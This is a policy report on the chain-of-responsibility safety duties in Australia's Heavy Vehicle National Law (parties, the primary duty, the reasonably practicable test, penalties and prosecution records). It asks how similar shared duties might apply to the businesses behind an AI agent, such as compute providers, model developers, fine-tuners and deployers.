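# Assigning safety duties along the AI supply chain: the precedent of Australia's heavy vehicle law

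## Shared safety duties in trucking and the parties behind an AI system

Chain of responsibility is a rule of Australian road transport law under which the driver of a heavy truck shares responsibility for its safety with the driver's employer and the businesses that send, pack, load and receive the goods. The rule is part of the Heavy Vehicle National Law (HVNL), which covers vehicles over 4.5 tonnes, and the National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR) enforces it. The regulator's summary, *Chain of Responsibility (CoR)*, describes these parties as accountable for the vehicle, the driver and the load throughout the journey.

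An AI system also has several businesses behind it. One rents out the chips, another trains the model, a third may alter it, and a fourth sets its task and provides the means to do it. When the system does harm, somebody has to decide which of them should have prevented it. Australia has been working on this kind of problem in trucking for more than twenty years, and its answer may or may not apply to AI.

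### Why a driver's offence can start in someone else's office

Much of the pressure to drive unsafely is financial. Rodger Walker, a long-distance truck driver, told an Australian parliamentary committee on fatigue in transport in 1999–2000 that he had "never ever worked harder to try and make nothing". By his figures, he earned an average of perhaps $1.04 or $1.05 a kilometre and spent 94 cents of it on fuel and tyres. That left about ten cents a kilometre for everything else, so the obvious way to earn more was to cover more distance, by driving either longer or faster.

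The way drivers were paid also encouraged them to break the law. After a truck and a coach collided near Cowper in New South Wales in 1989, the state coroner held an inquest into twenty deaths and found that the truck driver earned a fee for each trip plus a fee for each kilometre, a method the coroner called "decidedly unhealthy". Ten years later the South Australian coroner, reporting on a crash at Blanchetown, concluded that payment by the trip or the kilometre gave drivers an incentive to break the law. A pay agreement can also assume a certain speed. The Transport Workers Union told the committee that the industry's standard award calculated pay using an average of 75 km/h, while a recent non-union agreement used 90 km/h. For a 900-kilometre run, the non-union agreement would pay for ten hours instead of twelve, so a driver who averaged 75 km/h would work two hours unpaid.

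Customers can contribute to a driver's offence through deadlines, queues and loads. A shop may set a delivery deadline that is too tight for the distance. A warehouse may keep a truck waiting half the day, so that the driver, who may not be paid for the wait, starts a night's drive already tired. *The Legislation*, a commercial guide from Chain of Responsibility Online, lists long truck queues and dangerous schedules among the major causes of fatigue. A packer may also overload a container that the driver cannot see inside. In each case, the driver commits an offence that somebody else's decision led to.

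The impact statement for the national model law, the National Road Transport Commission's *Road Transport Reform (Compliance and Enforcement) Bill* (2003), explains why many hauliers do not refuse a job: entry to the industry is easy, profits are low, and many small operators often face big customers with substantial market power. *Australian Supply Chain Regulation* (Rawling, Shepherd and colleagues, 2017) collects accounts of how this works. One interviewee described a supermarket logistics manager whose stated goal was to cut logistics costs by 2% every year. The transport company then squeezed its own suppliers of tyres, repairs and fuel. Another passage describes a truck due for a service that runs for six more weeks because the contract leaves no margin. Most of these quotations come from union officials, who have a stake in the matter, although a business interviewee also spoke of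 the retailers' economic clout.

However, *Driver Fatigue* (2002), an Australian Transport Safety Bureau survey of long-distance trucking companies, found that operators seemed to have far more control over their schedules than they recognised or used. Firms that left fatigue management to the industry at large or to the working-hours rules were more likely to change a schedule for a customer than for a tired driver. So there was a case for making customers responsible too, but no case for relieving operators of responsibility.

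The law of the time dealt badly with this. It concentrated on drivers and operators, and *Beyond the driver* (2003) records that police in South Australia ran into practical difficulties when they tried to prosecute others over driving hours and bad scheduling. The parliamentary committee thought governments could do little about freight rates or payment methods, but suggested that the duty of care in workplace safety law could reasonably extend to businesses that use transport services. Chain of responsibility is roughly that compromise, since customers may still bargain over price but take on a legal responsibility for safety. Not everyone thinks this is enough. In UNSW's *Eight important ways to improve safety in the road transport industry* (2021), Professor Quinlan was still calling for effective regulation of supply chains and reasonable pay.

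The Commission defended the extension by arguing that it was fairer to prosecute those chiefly responsible and that the threat of prosecution would deter them. Its only evidence of deterrence came from Victoria, where 9.6% of trucks were overloaded, against a national average of 13.8%. Victorian officers who found a breach asked the driver a checklist of questions to learn whether the owner or operator was more to blame. The Commission admitted that other factors could affect the figures. Victoria was also pursuing owners and operators, not the customers who sent the goods. The case for reaching customers therefore rested on an argument about influence, and nobody had yet measured the effect.

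### From state laws to the law of August 2026

Until 2003 the states and territories each had their own enforcement provisions, and these varied widely. The National Road Transport Commission, set up in 1991 to make road law consistent, published a first proposal on enforcement in 1995. Transport ministers approved the resulting model law on 3 November 2003.

The model law assigned liability once a breach had occurred. If a truck was overweight, oversized or badly secured, the consignor (the business sending the goods), the packer, the loader, the operator and the driver were all liable, and the prosecutor did not have to prove intent. A consignor or loader had a defence if it could show that it neither knew nor could reasonably have known of the breach, and that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it. The defence was narrower for drivers and operators. The consignee, who receives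 the goods, was liable only for intentionally, recklessly or negligently inducing or rewarding the breach. The model law also required an accurate declaration of a sealed container's weight.

New South Wales took up the model in 2005. Its roads minister, Michael Costa, told parliament that the bill would apply to businesses whose "actions, inactions or demands" endangered people on the road, according to the NSW Legislative Council Hansard's *Road Transport (General) Bill* (2005). The bill required whoever in Australia consigned a container or arranged its transport by road to provide a declaration of its weight. By 2008 Victoria, Queensland and South Australia had also enacted the model, as the Parliament of Tasmania (2008) noted when considering Tasmania's own bill. Western Australia passed its version in May 2012, according to *Chain of Responsibility Frequently Asked Questions* (2017).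 The versions were not identical. ACT Hansard (2009) records that the model was not drafted as template legislation, and New South Wales gave drivers and operators a wider defence than the model did.

A single statute, the HVNL, then took effect on 10 February 2014 in five states and the Australian Capital Territory, according to NHVR's *Heavy Vehicle National Law and Regulations*. Western Australia and the Northern Territory did not adopt it, but their trucks come under the law when they enter a state or territory that did.

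The next change, in 2018, matters most for AI. The Australian Trucking Association (ATA) had complained that the law required "all reasonable steps" without defining them, and wanted the better-tested standard from workplace safety law, "so far as is reasonably practicable". *Chain of Responsibility* (Flitcroft, 2025) explains that the 2018 rewrite brought heavy vehicle law closer to workplace safety law. Each party now has a primary duty to keep its own transport activities safe so far as is reasonably practicable. Because this duty starts from the party's own conduct rather than from a breach such as an overweight truck, it can apply without a set limit like a maximum weight, and no such limit exists for most of what AI agents do.

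The latest amendments passed the Queensland Parliament on 18 November 2025. They revise accreditation and fatigue rules and bar drivers from driving when unfit for any reason, according to NHVR's *HVNL reform implementation test* (2026). They came into operation on 1 August 2026, and NHVR's *A new era of regulation* (2026) describes them as the most significant overhaul since the law was introduced in 2012.

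### Who stands behind an AI agent

An AI agent is a system, usually with a large language model at its core, that pursues a goal and can use software tools, enlist other AI systems and act directly, for instance by making a payment. The human user chooses the goal, and the agent works out how to reach it (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*).

Suppose an insurer wants an agent to settle small claims. A model developer has trained a general model on rented chips. A software firm, the fine-tuner, trains that model further on old claim files and sells the result to the insurer. The insurer becomes the agent deployer when it connects the model to its claims database, lets it pay out up to a set amount and puts it to work. (Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model, while the EU's AI Act uses it for the business that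 puts the system to use.) Staff give the agent its daily instructions. The claimant, who had no part in any of this, receives a refusal.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Who rents the hardware, how much of it and for how long | Whether that customer gets the hardware |
| Model developer | The model's limits and known failures, but not how customers will use it | Training, built-in safeguards, terms of access |
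| Fine-tuner | Its own training data and the intended field of use, but often little about the original model | How the model behaves in that field |
| Agent deployer | The task, the tools and the people affected, but perhaps not faults that others found earlier | Permissions, spending limits, human checks, whether to use the agent at all |
| Person using the agent | The instructions given and the results that come back | The instructions, and whether to rely on the result |

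The entries on what developers, adapters and business users know follow Reed and colleagues. The compute provider's entry is inferred from what a provider needs to know to bill its customers, and the column on what each party can change is also mostly inference. Real supply chains vary more than the table shows. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes systems that a company builds for its own use, systems that call another company's model through a software connection (an API), and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a particular customer. One company can fill several rows at once, and Flitcroft makes the same point about businesses in the transport chain.

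Reed and colleagues conclude that none of these parties understands the entire system. (Microsoft, which sells cloud computing and AI, funded the research.) Sometimes a supplier knows of a risk and doesn't disclose it, probably for commercial reasons, and sometimes a supplier has created a risk without noticing. The hardest case is a risk that no party creates alone. Say the insurer's old claim files date from years when staff were under orders to close cases quickly, and the agent has learned to do the same. While a clerk checks every refusal, little harm results. Then the insurer, pleased with the savings, moves the clerk to other work. The software firm does not know that the clerk has gone, the insurer does not know about the old orders, and the developer knows neither.

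Brown adds that the firm that deals with the public may be a small business without the power, access or capability to fix what is wrong. It needs information from its suppliers and a way to send problems back to the supplier that can repair them. A small haulier with a big customer is in a partly similar position, because there too the party closest to the harm has the least leverage over its causes. But in trucking the powerful party is often the buyer, who presses on price and time, while in AI it is more often the seller, since only a handful of companies have the computing resources to train the largest models. The truck driver also usually knows that the deadline is impossible, whereas the business using an AI agent may not know that anything is wrong.

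### One duty for all of them?

A single duty, scaled to each party's influence, might cover everyone in the table. Reed and colleagues propose part of this. They would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, but keep the regulated business that uses the AI as the primary responsible party. The trucking duty does not rank the parties this way. Each party is responsible for its own activities, and one party's failure does not excuse another's.

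Harm from AI agents is harder to foresee than harm from trucking. Anyone in the freight business can predict what happens when a driver has been awake for twenty hours. Reed and colleagues argue that agents are harder to predict than employees, and that the explanation an agent gives for a decision may not be the true one. They also cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposes that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. If that is right, a duty to do what is reasonably practicable might require very little in the cases where the agent is most dangerous. A natural reply is that the trucking standard also counts what a party ought to have known, so a developer who never tested the system, or an insurer who never asked about it, could not plead ignorance. The main thing a drafter has to settle is probably how much the "ought to have known" test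 can require of the parties behind an AI system.

Nobody seems to have proposed Australia's heavy vehicle law by name as a model for AI. Flitcroft notes that the principle of shared responsibility is gaining recognition around the world, but the observation covers only other modes of transport. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, applies the phrase "chain of responsibility" to the EU's rules on AI providers and deployers, and wants to trace responsibility further back to the people who supplied a model's data and ranked its outputs. The phrase appears only in passing, however, and the argument does not draw on trucking law. The draft duties for AI parties in the later sections are therefore this report's own, worked out from the Australian statute and its record, and no legislature or scholar has yet tested them.

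## What Australian heavy vehicle law requires of each party

What a party ought to have known is one part of the test for a safety duty under the HVNL. In the State of Queensland's *Heavy Vehicle National Law (Queensland)* (2026), the text in force since 1 August 2026, the chapter on safety duties fills eight of more than six hundred pages. Most of the rest deals with weights, rest breaks, work diaries, permits and inspectors' powers. Each participating jurisdiction applies the law through its own Act, so details may differ a little from the Queensland text.

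### The ten parties

Section 5 lists ten parties in the chain of responsibility and defines them mostly by what they do.

| Party | Who counts |
|---|---|
| Employer | Whoever employs the driver |
| Prime contractor | Whoever engages a self-employed driver under a contract for services |
| Operator | Whoever is responsible for controlling or directing the use of the vehicle |
| Scheduler | Whoever schedules the trip, or the driver's hours of work and rest |
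| Consignor | Whoever agrees to appear as consignor in the transport documents, or engages the operator directly or through an intermediary |
| Consignee | Whoever agrees to appear as the recipient in the documents, or actually receives the goods |
| Packer | Whoever puts the goods in packaging, or supervises or manages that work |
| Loading manager | Whoever runs premises that load or unload at least five heavy vehicles a day on average, or supervises the loading there |
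| Loader | Whoever puts the goods or the container on the vehicle |
| Unloader | Whoever takes them off |

A supermarket that packs goods at its own warehouse, loads them and receives them at its shops is packer, loader, consignor and consignee, and probably loading manager as well. If the documents name no consignor and nobody engaged the operator, the consignor is whoever had the goods immediately before the trip. Only the loading manager's role has a size threshold, so a corner shop that takes two truck deliveries a day has no loading manager, although its owner is still a consignee. Section 16 extends the law, as far as possible, to acts outside the jurisdiction, so being elsewhere does not in itself exempt a party.

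The driver is not on the list and has a separate duty not to drive while tired or unfit. The list also leaves out the company that built the truck and the workshop that services it. A wider category in the Act, the "responsible person", includes weighbridge owners and suppliers of vehicle-tracking systems, but being a responsible person does not by itself create the primary duty. A model developer arguably resembles a truck manufacturer more than a consignor, so the trucking list has no ready category for the developer if it is copied for AI.

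### Sharing responsibility without passing it on

Section 26A makes safety the shared responsibility of every party in the chain. A party's level of responsibility for an activity depends on the functions it performs, the nature of the risk, and its capacity to control, eliminate or minimise that risk. Job titles and contractual descriptions do not determine a party's responsibility, so a firm that calls itself a freight broker is a scheduler if it sets the drivers' departure times.

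Under section 26B, a party cannot transfer its duty to anyone else. Several parties can owe the same duty at once, and each must meet the full legal standard whatever the others do. Each must act to the extent that it can influence and control the matter, and an agreement that claims to limit or remove that capacity does not reduce what the party must do. So a quarry that signs away its right to check trucks leaving its own gate is still responsible as if it could check them.

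The Act does not divide responsibility into percentages, so each business has to judge for itself how much influence it has, and a court may later disagree. This uncertainty comes with having one rule that can cover both a national retailer and a farmer sending one load of hay.

Nobody can transfer the duty, but the law lets some parties recover some of the cost of a breach from others earlier in the chain. Suppose a declaration understates a container's weight, making the truck overweight. Under section 199, an operator or driver who reasonably relied on the declaration can recover losses, including any fine, from the business responsible for the container, usually its consignor. That business can then recover a share from whoever supplied the wrong figure. The rule is narrow, but it gives everyone who passes on a weight a financial reason to get it right.

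### The primary duty

Under section 26C, each party must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the safety of its own transport activities. These include business practices and decisions as well as physical work, so signing a haulage contract or setting a delivery slot counts as much as tying down a load. The duty doesn't extend to other parties' activities, so a consignor doesn't have to guarantee that the haulier's brakes work.

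The section requires a party to eliminate public risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and to minimise the rest. "Public risk" covers harm to the environment and damage to roads and bridges as well as danger to people. The party must also ensure, to the same standard, that its conduct does not directly or indirectly cause or encourage the driver to speed, or encourage the driver or anyone else to break the HVNL.

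That last requirement is broader than it looks because the law defines "cause" to include contributing to something and "encourage" to include giving an incentive. A bonus for early arrival could therefore breach the duty if only a speeding driver could earn it. So could a heavy penalty for lateness, since entering into a contract counts as conduct. It is less clear whether a low freight rate could breach the duty by itself. The definitions allow that argument, but the Act sets no minimum rate, and a prosecutor would presumably have to link the price to a particular kind of breach.

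### The reasonably practicable test, factor by factor

The Act defines "reasonably practicable" as what a party is, or was at a particular time, reasonably able to do after weighing all relevant matters, six of which it names. A distribution centre where trucks often queue for four hours to unload can illustrate them.

The first factor in the definition is the likelihood of the risk. Some of these drivers will already have driven most of the day. The fatigue rules count time in the driver's seat with the engine running as work, so a driver who creeps forward in the queue uses up legal working hours. Some drivers will quite likely leave tired or short of hours.

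The effort required also depends on the harm that could result. A tired driver in a loaded truck can kill several people, so preventing fatigue justifies more effort than preventing crushed cartons.

The next factor in the definition is what the party knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk. The centre's gate records show when each truck arrived and left, so its managers could hardly claim not to know about the queue. Section 632 lets a court consider a party's abilities, experience, expertise, qualifications and training, along with the circumstances of the offence. A court would therefore expect a retailer with a transport department to know more than a shopkeeper. If the same provision applied to AI, a court would expect more of a company that trains models than of a shop that uses one.

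A party may understand a risk but not know how to address it, and the question then is whether it should have found out. The centre ought to know about booking systems, rest areas and phoning drivers when a dock is free.

The remedies must also be available and suitable. The centre can probably buy a booking system, but it may not have the land for a rest area. A sign telling drivers to rest would be available but not suitable, because drivers can't rest in a queue that keeps moving.

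The last factor is cost, including whether it is "grossly disproportionate to the likelihood of the risk or damage". Because of the word "grossly", a measure does not become impracticable merely by costing somewhat more than it seems to be worth. But the phrase compares cost only with likelihood, not with the severity of the harm. Read by itself, it would justify very little spending to prevent an unlikely catastrophe. A court need not read it that way, because the harm is already one of the matters to weigh. But some of the worst harms from AI may also be improbable, so drafters of an AI law would do better to compare cost with likelihood and severity together.

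Codes of practice, which the regulator can issue under section 705, can make the test less open-ended. Under section 632A, a court may treat such a code as evidence of what is known about a hazard and may rely on it in deciding what was reasonably practicable. A defendant may still argue that a different method was at least as safe, but must give 28 days' notice of that evidence. This treatment applies only to codes issued under section 705. The regulator's broader guide to the primary duty and the executives' duty is its Master Code, which it updated in January 2026 for the first time since 2018, according to Prime Mover Magazine's *NHVR's 2026 Master Code raises industry benchmark*.

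### What executives must do themselves

Section 26D requires the executives of any business that owes a safety duty to personally exercise due diligence to ensure that the business complies with that duty. In a company, "executive" means a director or anyone else who takes part in management, whatever their title. An executive who serves as a volunteer is exempt.

Due diligence includes taking reasonable steps to:

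- keep up to date on how to conduct transport activities safely;
- understand the company's own transport activities and their hazards;
- ensure that the company has, and uses, the resources and processes to deal with those hazards;
- ensure that it has a process for receiving information about hazards and incidents, and for responding in good time;
- verify that people are actually using these resources and processes.

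The final item is the most demanding. A director who approves a fatigue policy but never asks whether the dispatchers follow it has not fulfilled the duty. A complaints inbox that nobody reads would also not satisfy the requirement about incoming information.

Under section 26D, a court can convict an executive even if nobody has prosecuted the company. The executive faces the same maximum penalties as an individual who commits the corresponding offence against the primary duty, so in the worst cases could go to prison. An executive can be at fault under this section for failing to find out about the conduct, whereas the older kind of liability, which survives in section 636 for a list of other offences, applies only to an executive who "knowingly authorised or permitted" it.

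The duty applies to executives of retailers and manufacturers as much as to those of trucking companies. The section makes no exception for a supermarket's head of logistics who has never thought of the job as involving road safety.

### When a request is an offence

Section 26E covers more people than the primary duty does, because it applies to any "person" and not only to the ten parties. Nobody may ask, direct or require a driver or a party in the chain to do something if the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, that it would cause the driver to:

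- exceed a speed limit;
- drive while unfit or impaired by fatigue;
- break the limits on hours of work and rest;
- break some other law in order to avoid those fatigue, fitness or hours breaches.

A parallel rule for contracts is slightly wider. It also covers a contract that would encourage the driver to commit such a breach, or encourage another party to cause one.

Imagine that a furniture maker tells a haulier to collect a load at 8 a.m. and deliver it 900 kilometres away by 5 p.m., on roads where the limit is 100 km/h. The arithmetic depends on the rest rule. Worked examples in sections 247 and 252 show how it operates for a driver on standard hours, the default limits for heavier trucks. The driver must take 15 continuous minutes of rest after at most 5¼ hours of work, and must have had a second 15 minutes by the time the work adds up to 7½ hours. The nine-hour trip must therefore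 include 30 minutes of rest, which leaves 8½ hours for driving:

900 km ÷ 8.5 hours ≈ 106 km/h

The driver cannot average 106 km/h without breaking the limit. Even without both breaks, the truck would have to hold exactly 100 km/h the whole way, never slowing for a hill or traffic light or stopping for fuel. A second driver would not help either. The Act lets a driver postpone a short break by up to 45 minutes if there is nowhere suitable to stop, but the driver must still take it. At a steady 100 km/h, the trip takes nine and a half hours including both breaks. At a more realistic average of 85 km/h, the driving alone takes about 10 hours 35 minutes. The driver then needs four short breaks, so the whole trip takes more than eleven and a half hours.

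The furniture maker has asked the operator, a party in the chain, to do something that nobody can do lawfully. The maker ought to know this, since the distance and the speed limit are easy to look up. On the wording of section 26E, the request itself appears to be the offence, even if the operator refuses and the trip never happens. The facts could still be disputed, since "by 5 p.m." might have been a hope and not a demand, and the maker might routinely have accepted deliveries the next morning.

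A ten-hour deadline is a less clear case. The required average falls to about 95 km/h, which is possible in theory but doubtful on most roads, so a prosecutor would need evidence about the route, the traffic and how long the trip normally takes. Most disputed deadlines are probably unclear in this way.

### Three grades of offence

The same deadline could also put the furniture maker in breach of its primary duty, which carries much higher penalties. NHVR's *Schedule of Infringement Penalties and Demerit Points 1 August 2026/30 June 2027* gives the current maximum fines.

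| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 (section 26F) | The party owed the primary duty; its conduct exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury or illness; it was reckless about that risk; it had no reasonable excuse | $436,850, five years in prison, or both | $4,230,550 |
| Category 2 (section 26G) | The party owed the duty and breached it; the breach exposed a person or class of people to a risk of death or serious injury or illness | $212,090 | $2,120,880 |
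| Category 3 (section 26H) | The party owed the duty and breached it | $70,580 | $705,820 |
| Prohibited request or contract (section 26E) | The person made the request or contract, and knew or ought to have known that it would have the prohibited effect | $28,230 | $141,150 |

The figures in the Act are lower, such as $3 million for a company in category 1, because NHVR adjusts the maximums for inflation every July. The company figure for section 26E is not in the schedule but follows from a rule in the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Heavy Vehicle National Law (NSW)*. Where the law gives only one maximum fine, a company's maximum is five times that amount. Officers cannot issue infringement notices (on-the-spot fines) for any of these offences, so a court has to hear the case.

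None of the categories requires a crash, an injury or an offence by the driver. Even category 1 concerns exposure to a risk. It differs from category 2 mainly in requiring recklessness, which roughly means seeing the risk and going ahead anyway. If the prosecutor charges category 1 but cannot prove recklessness, section 26I allows the court to convict on a lower category. That provision dates only from August 2026.

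Workplace safety law applies alongside the HVNL. Under section 18, a business must comply with both laws where it can, and with workplace safety law where the two conflict. Compliance with the HVNL is not in itself evidence of compliance with workplace safety law. If the same conduct breaks both laws, the offender can be punished only once.

### From the driver's breach to the party's own conduct

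The primary duty is much newer than chain of responsibility. For many offences, the HVNL at first followed the 2003 model law, in which liability began with a breach on the road. For example, NHVR's *National Heavy Vehicle Law- 2014 Court Imposed and Infringement Penalties* (2014) includes a rule that made "each relevant party" liable for a driver's failure to carry a copy of a permit. The State of Queensland's (2018) reprint of 1 October 2018 contains the new chapter, with its principles, primary duty and executive duty.

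If an inspector found an overweight truck, the model law required the prosecutor to prove only the excess weight and the loader's role in the job. The loader then had to prove its defence, including the central point that it had taken all reasonable steps.

Today the prosecution must prove that the loader failed to do something reasonably practicable, because that standard is part of the duty. In practice, the prosecution must identify the missing measure, such as a weighbridge check before departure, and show that the loader could reasonably have taken it. The Act expressly assigns the burden of proof only for the "reasonable excuse" in category 1, where the prosecution must prove that there was none. For everything else, the ordinary criminal rule applies, and the prosecution must prove each element beyond reasonable doubt.

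The change made the law wider but harder to use. A prosecutor no longer has to wait for an overweight truck or a tired driver, and can charge a warehouse over a dangerous queue before anyone is hurt. But proving that a warehouse was badly run takes far more evidence than proving that a truck was too heavy. Prosecutors would face the same difficulty under an AI law that adopted the wider rule.

The defence still bears some of the burden of proof. Under section 635, an act by an employee or agent within the scope of their authority counts as the company's own, unless the company proves that it could not have prevented the act by reasonable diligence. A defendant who relies on an emergency or an officer's direction as a defence must also prove it.

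### What changed in August 2026

The latest amendments came from a review that began in 2018 (Lancaster, 2025, *Heavy Vehicle National Law passes Parliament*). Nicole Rosie, the regulator's chief executive, told NHVR readers that the result was a move from a compliance-focused approach towards "proactive risk management" and shared responsibility. For parties off the road, though, most of that move had already happened in 2018. The contents list of the State of Queensland's *Heavy Vehicle National Law Amendment Act 2025* (2025) shows changes to the sections on executives and prohibited requests, and the new rule on alternative verdicts, but no changes to the principles, the primary duty or the three categories of offence.

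The clearest new obligation falls on drivers. Section 228 used to forbid driving while impaired by fatigue, and now also forbids driving while unfit, meaning not healthy or fit enough to drive safely. The section applies to every heavy vehicle, whereas the limits on working hours cover only the heavier "fatigue-regulated" ones and certain buses. The driver's maximum fine more than tripled to $28,230, one of the largest increases listed in Big Rigs' *50 penalties will go up and 21 penalties will go down* (2026).

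A driver who obeys every work and rest limit can still break the law, because section 226 allows a court to find that the driver was impaired or unfit. For example, a driver with a fever could be breaking the law an hour after setting out.

The wider rule for drivers also widens every other party's duties. Since no party may encourage a driver to break the HVNL, a dispatcher who presses a sick driver to finish a run now risks breaching the primary duty. Section 26E also covers such a request, and its maximum fine was $14,120, half the present amount, according to NHVR's schedule for July 2026. How far this extends to a distant customer again depends on what the customer ought to have known. A dock supervisor may notice that a driver is confused or can barely stay awake, but a purchasing manager three states away usually cannot.

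The other main change concerns safety management systems, which are sets of policies and procedures for identifying an operator's risks, assessing them and specifying controls. The State of Queensland's text defines such a system in section 457A as something that an operator has, and sections 461 and 462 make one a condition of accreditation. Accreditation is voluntary and only an operator may apply for it, so a consignor or a packer could not obtain it. Some consultancies tell businesses that these systems are now compulsory for the whole chain, but the text does not support that. The law firm Holding Redlich accurately described them as mandatory "for accreditation benefits" while the bill was still before parliament.

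A business without accreditation still owes the primary duty, and without any procedures it would struggle to show that it manages its risks. Its executives must also ensure that it has processes for dealing with hazards. A large consignor therefore probably needs something like a safety management system, but it can design that system for its own business and doesn't need an approved auditor. A small consignor may need only a few written rules and someone who enforces them.

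Accreditation offers an operator flexibility. General safety accreditation requires a system that meets a standard approved by ministers, and an approved auditor must state that it does. An operator that holds this accreditation can also apply for alternative compliance accreditation, which replaces some of the ordinary rules, such as those on working hours, with others that suit its business better. The regulator may grant this only if the alternative will be at least as safe as the ordinary rule. Accreditation lasts at most three years, and the regulator can suspend it immediately if there is a serious risk to the public. Accreditations granted before August 2026 continue for now under transitional rules.

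Section 632B makes an approved auditor's audit of an operator's system admissible in a prosecution over the primary duty or the matching duty of executives. The section does not limit the use of audits to the defence, although Holding Redlich described it as a way to use them as evidence of compliance. If an audit found a weakness and the operator did nothing to fix it for a year, the audit would be good evidence for the prosecutor that the operator knew about the weakness.

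## How often parties off the road are prosecuted

NHVR rarely charges anyone with breaching the safety duties, and the defendant is usually a trucking business or someone who works in one. NHVR's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) counts 12 "supply chain prosecutions and related actions" in the year to June 2025, up from 7 the year before. In 2024–25, NHVR's officers also stopped trucks at the roadside 164,663 times, and the courts dealt with 1,825 matters that its lawyers handled.

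Some or all of the 12 may have had nothing to do with customers. NHVR defines the measure as the number of defendants it charged under Chapter 1A of the HVNL, the chapter on safety duties. Operators and their directors also owe duties under that chapter, and the figure combines every role. A company charged along with three of its directors counts as four defendants.

| Enforcement in 2024–25 | Number |
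|---|---|
| Roadside intercepts | 164,663 |
| Court matters of every kind | 1,825 |
| Improvement notices | 29 |
| Defendants charged under Chapter 1A | 12 |
| Supervisory intervention orders | 12 |
| Enforceable undertakings | 4 |

An officer can issue an improvement notice, which directs a business to fix a breach by a set date. An enforceable undertaking is a binding promise of reform that NHVR accepts in place of prosecution. A court can make a supervisory intervention order, which requires an offender to carry out set improvements. The 12 orders may not all have been made against the 12 defendants, because courts also make such orders for ordinary offences like overloading.

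NHVR therefore charged about one defendant under the safety duties for every 150 court matters and every 13,700 trucks stopped. These ratios are rough because NHVR counts a charge in the year it files it, though a court may deal with it much later, and because the 1,825 court matters include offences against state law. But no plausible correction would make cases against parties off the road common. Big Rigs' *Regulator posts $28 million deficit in latest financial report* (2025) says NHVR released the figures in mid-November 2025, so those for 2025–26 are due around the end of 2026.

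### Where NHVR spends its money

On-road compliance cost NHVR A$165.2 million in 2024–25, or 57% of its total spending. That was about 22 times the A$7.5 million it spent on investigating businesses. Issuing road access permits also cost more than investigations, at A$11.2 million. Prosecutions cost A$13.6 million, but only part of that went to safety duty cases, because it also covered the rest of the 1,825 matters.

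The imbalance affects which offences are detected. An officer at the roadside can weigh an axle, test the brakes and read a work diary. Somebody trying to find out why a driver was short of sleep has to obtain the delivery contract, the booking records and perhaps the emails between the customer and the haulier. NHVR found almost 5,000 fatigue offences in 2025, according to OwnerDriver. Presumably some of those drivers had lost hours in a customer's queue, but an officer cannot learn that from the diary alone.

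Roadside inspections need a lot of people (44% of NHVR's 1,060 employees work in on-road roles), and they sometimes provide the first evidence for a larger case, so it would be unfair to treat all the money spent on them as withheld from off-road cases. The annual report's example of action against "upstream" parties began when officers kept finding overweight trucks that they could trace to one company. A court eventually convicted the company of a category 1 offence and also fined its three directors. NHVR does not say what role the company had in the supply chain, so the example may not involve a customer.

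### Who appears in the sentencing table

NHVR's *Primary Duty Matters*, a table that helps lawyers compare sentences, is a better guide to the defendants' roles. It has 19 entries from August 2020 to November 2023, and NHVR seems not to have published a later edition. Some defendants had more than one role, such as operator and scheduler, and the count below uses the role NHVR listed first.

| Party | Entries |
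|---|---|
| Operator | 14 |
| Employer | 2 |
| Scheduler | 2 |
| Consignor | 1 |
| Prime contractor, consignee, packer, loading manager, loader or unloader | 0 |

The entries cover 24 defendants (12 companies and 12 individuals) but probably only 16 businesses, because some defendants were from the same business. For example, two entries arose from a single job interview where a supervisor let the applicant drive a truck full of live chickens, and three Tasmanian entries appear to concern one company, its director and its scheduler.

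The two schedulers are off-road parties in the literal sense that a scheduler does not drive or operate a truck, but both worked inside trucking businesses and organised the drivers whose hours were at issue. The consignor is the only customer in the table.

Fourteen of the 19 entries concern drivers' hours, fatigue or fitness to drive, and every defendant in those 14 was on the trucking side. The consignor's offence concerned how goods were loaded and restrained in a shipping container, and it came to light after the truck rolled over. Part of the original argument for chain of responsibility was that customers' deadlines and queues exhaust drivers, but no customer in the table was convicted over an exhausted driver. The table covers only the primary duty and the executives' duty, so it would not include a conviction for a prohibited request under section 26E.

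Courts sentenced 23 of the 24 defendants, and all 23 had pleaded guilty. NHVR withdrew its charges against the other defendant, a director who agreed to stay out of transport for a year. Because of the guilty pleas, no court had to decide, after hearing both sides, whether a particular precaution was reasonably practicable, so a consignor who wants to know how much checking is enough will find little guidance in these cases.

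The table is probably incomplete even for the years it covers. It has 15 entries up to July 2023, but NHVR's prosecutors say they had closed 23 primary duty matters by then. The gap is widest for 2021, when they closed seven matters and the table lists one. NHVR may have selected the cases it thought most useful, or some of the closed matters may have ended without a sentence.

### What the prosecutors' own figures add

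That count of 23 comes from a fact sheet on NHVR's prosecutions unit (NHVR, 2023), which gives yearly totals up to July 2023, when it was issued.

| Measure | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary duty matters started | 1 | 3 | 10 | 26 | 23 |
| Primary duty matters closed | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Supervisory intervention orders | 0 | 0 | 5 | 38 | 63 |
| Enforceable undertakings | 0 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 6 |

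The duty took effect in October 2018, and NHVR started four matters in the next two calendar years. The total then rose quickly, reaching 63 by July 2023. Of these, 40 were still open, so the sentencing table reflects only the early part of this work.

The fact sheet also divides the cases then before the courts by role: 45% operators, 29% executives, 10% employers, 10% loading managers, 3% schedulers and 3% loaders. NHVR attaches these percentages to "20 primary duty (PD) charges", which cannot be right, since 29% of 20 is 5.8. The smallest total that fits is 31, with 14 operators, nine executives, three employers, three loading managers, one scheduler and one loader. Most likely, NHVR had 20 cases in progress against 31 defendants.

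On that reading, four of the 31 defendants, or 13%, had loading roles. Parties off the road make up a larger share here than in the sentencing table, where neither loading role appears. The four defendants' cases may have finished after November 2023, ended without a conviction, or been left out of the table. NHVR had therefore begun to charge the people who put goods on trucks, but it had no case in progress at that time against anyone as a packer, consignor (sender) or consignee (receiver).

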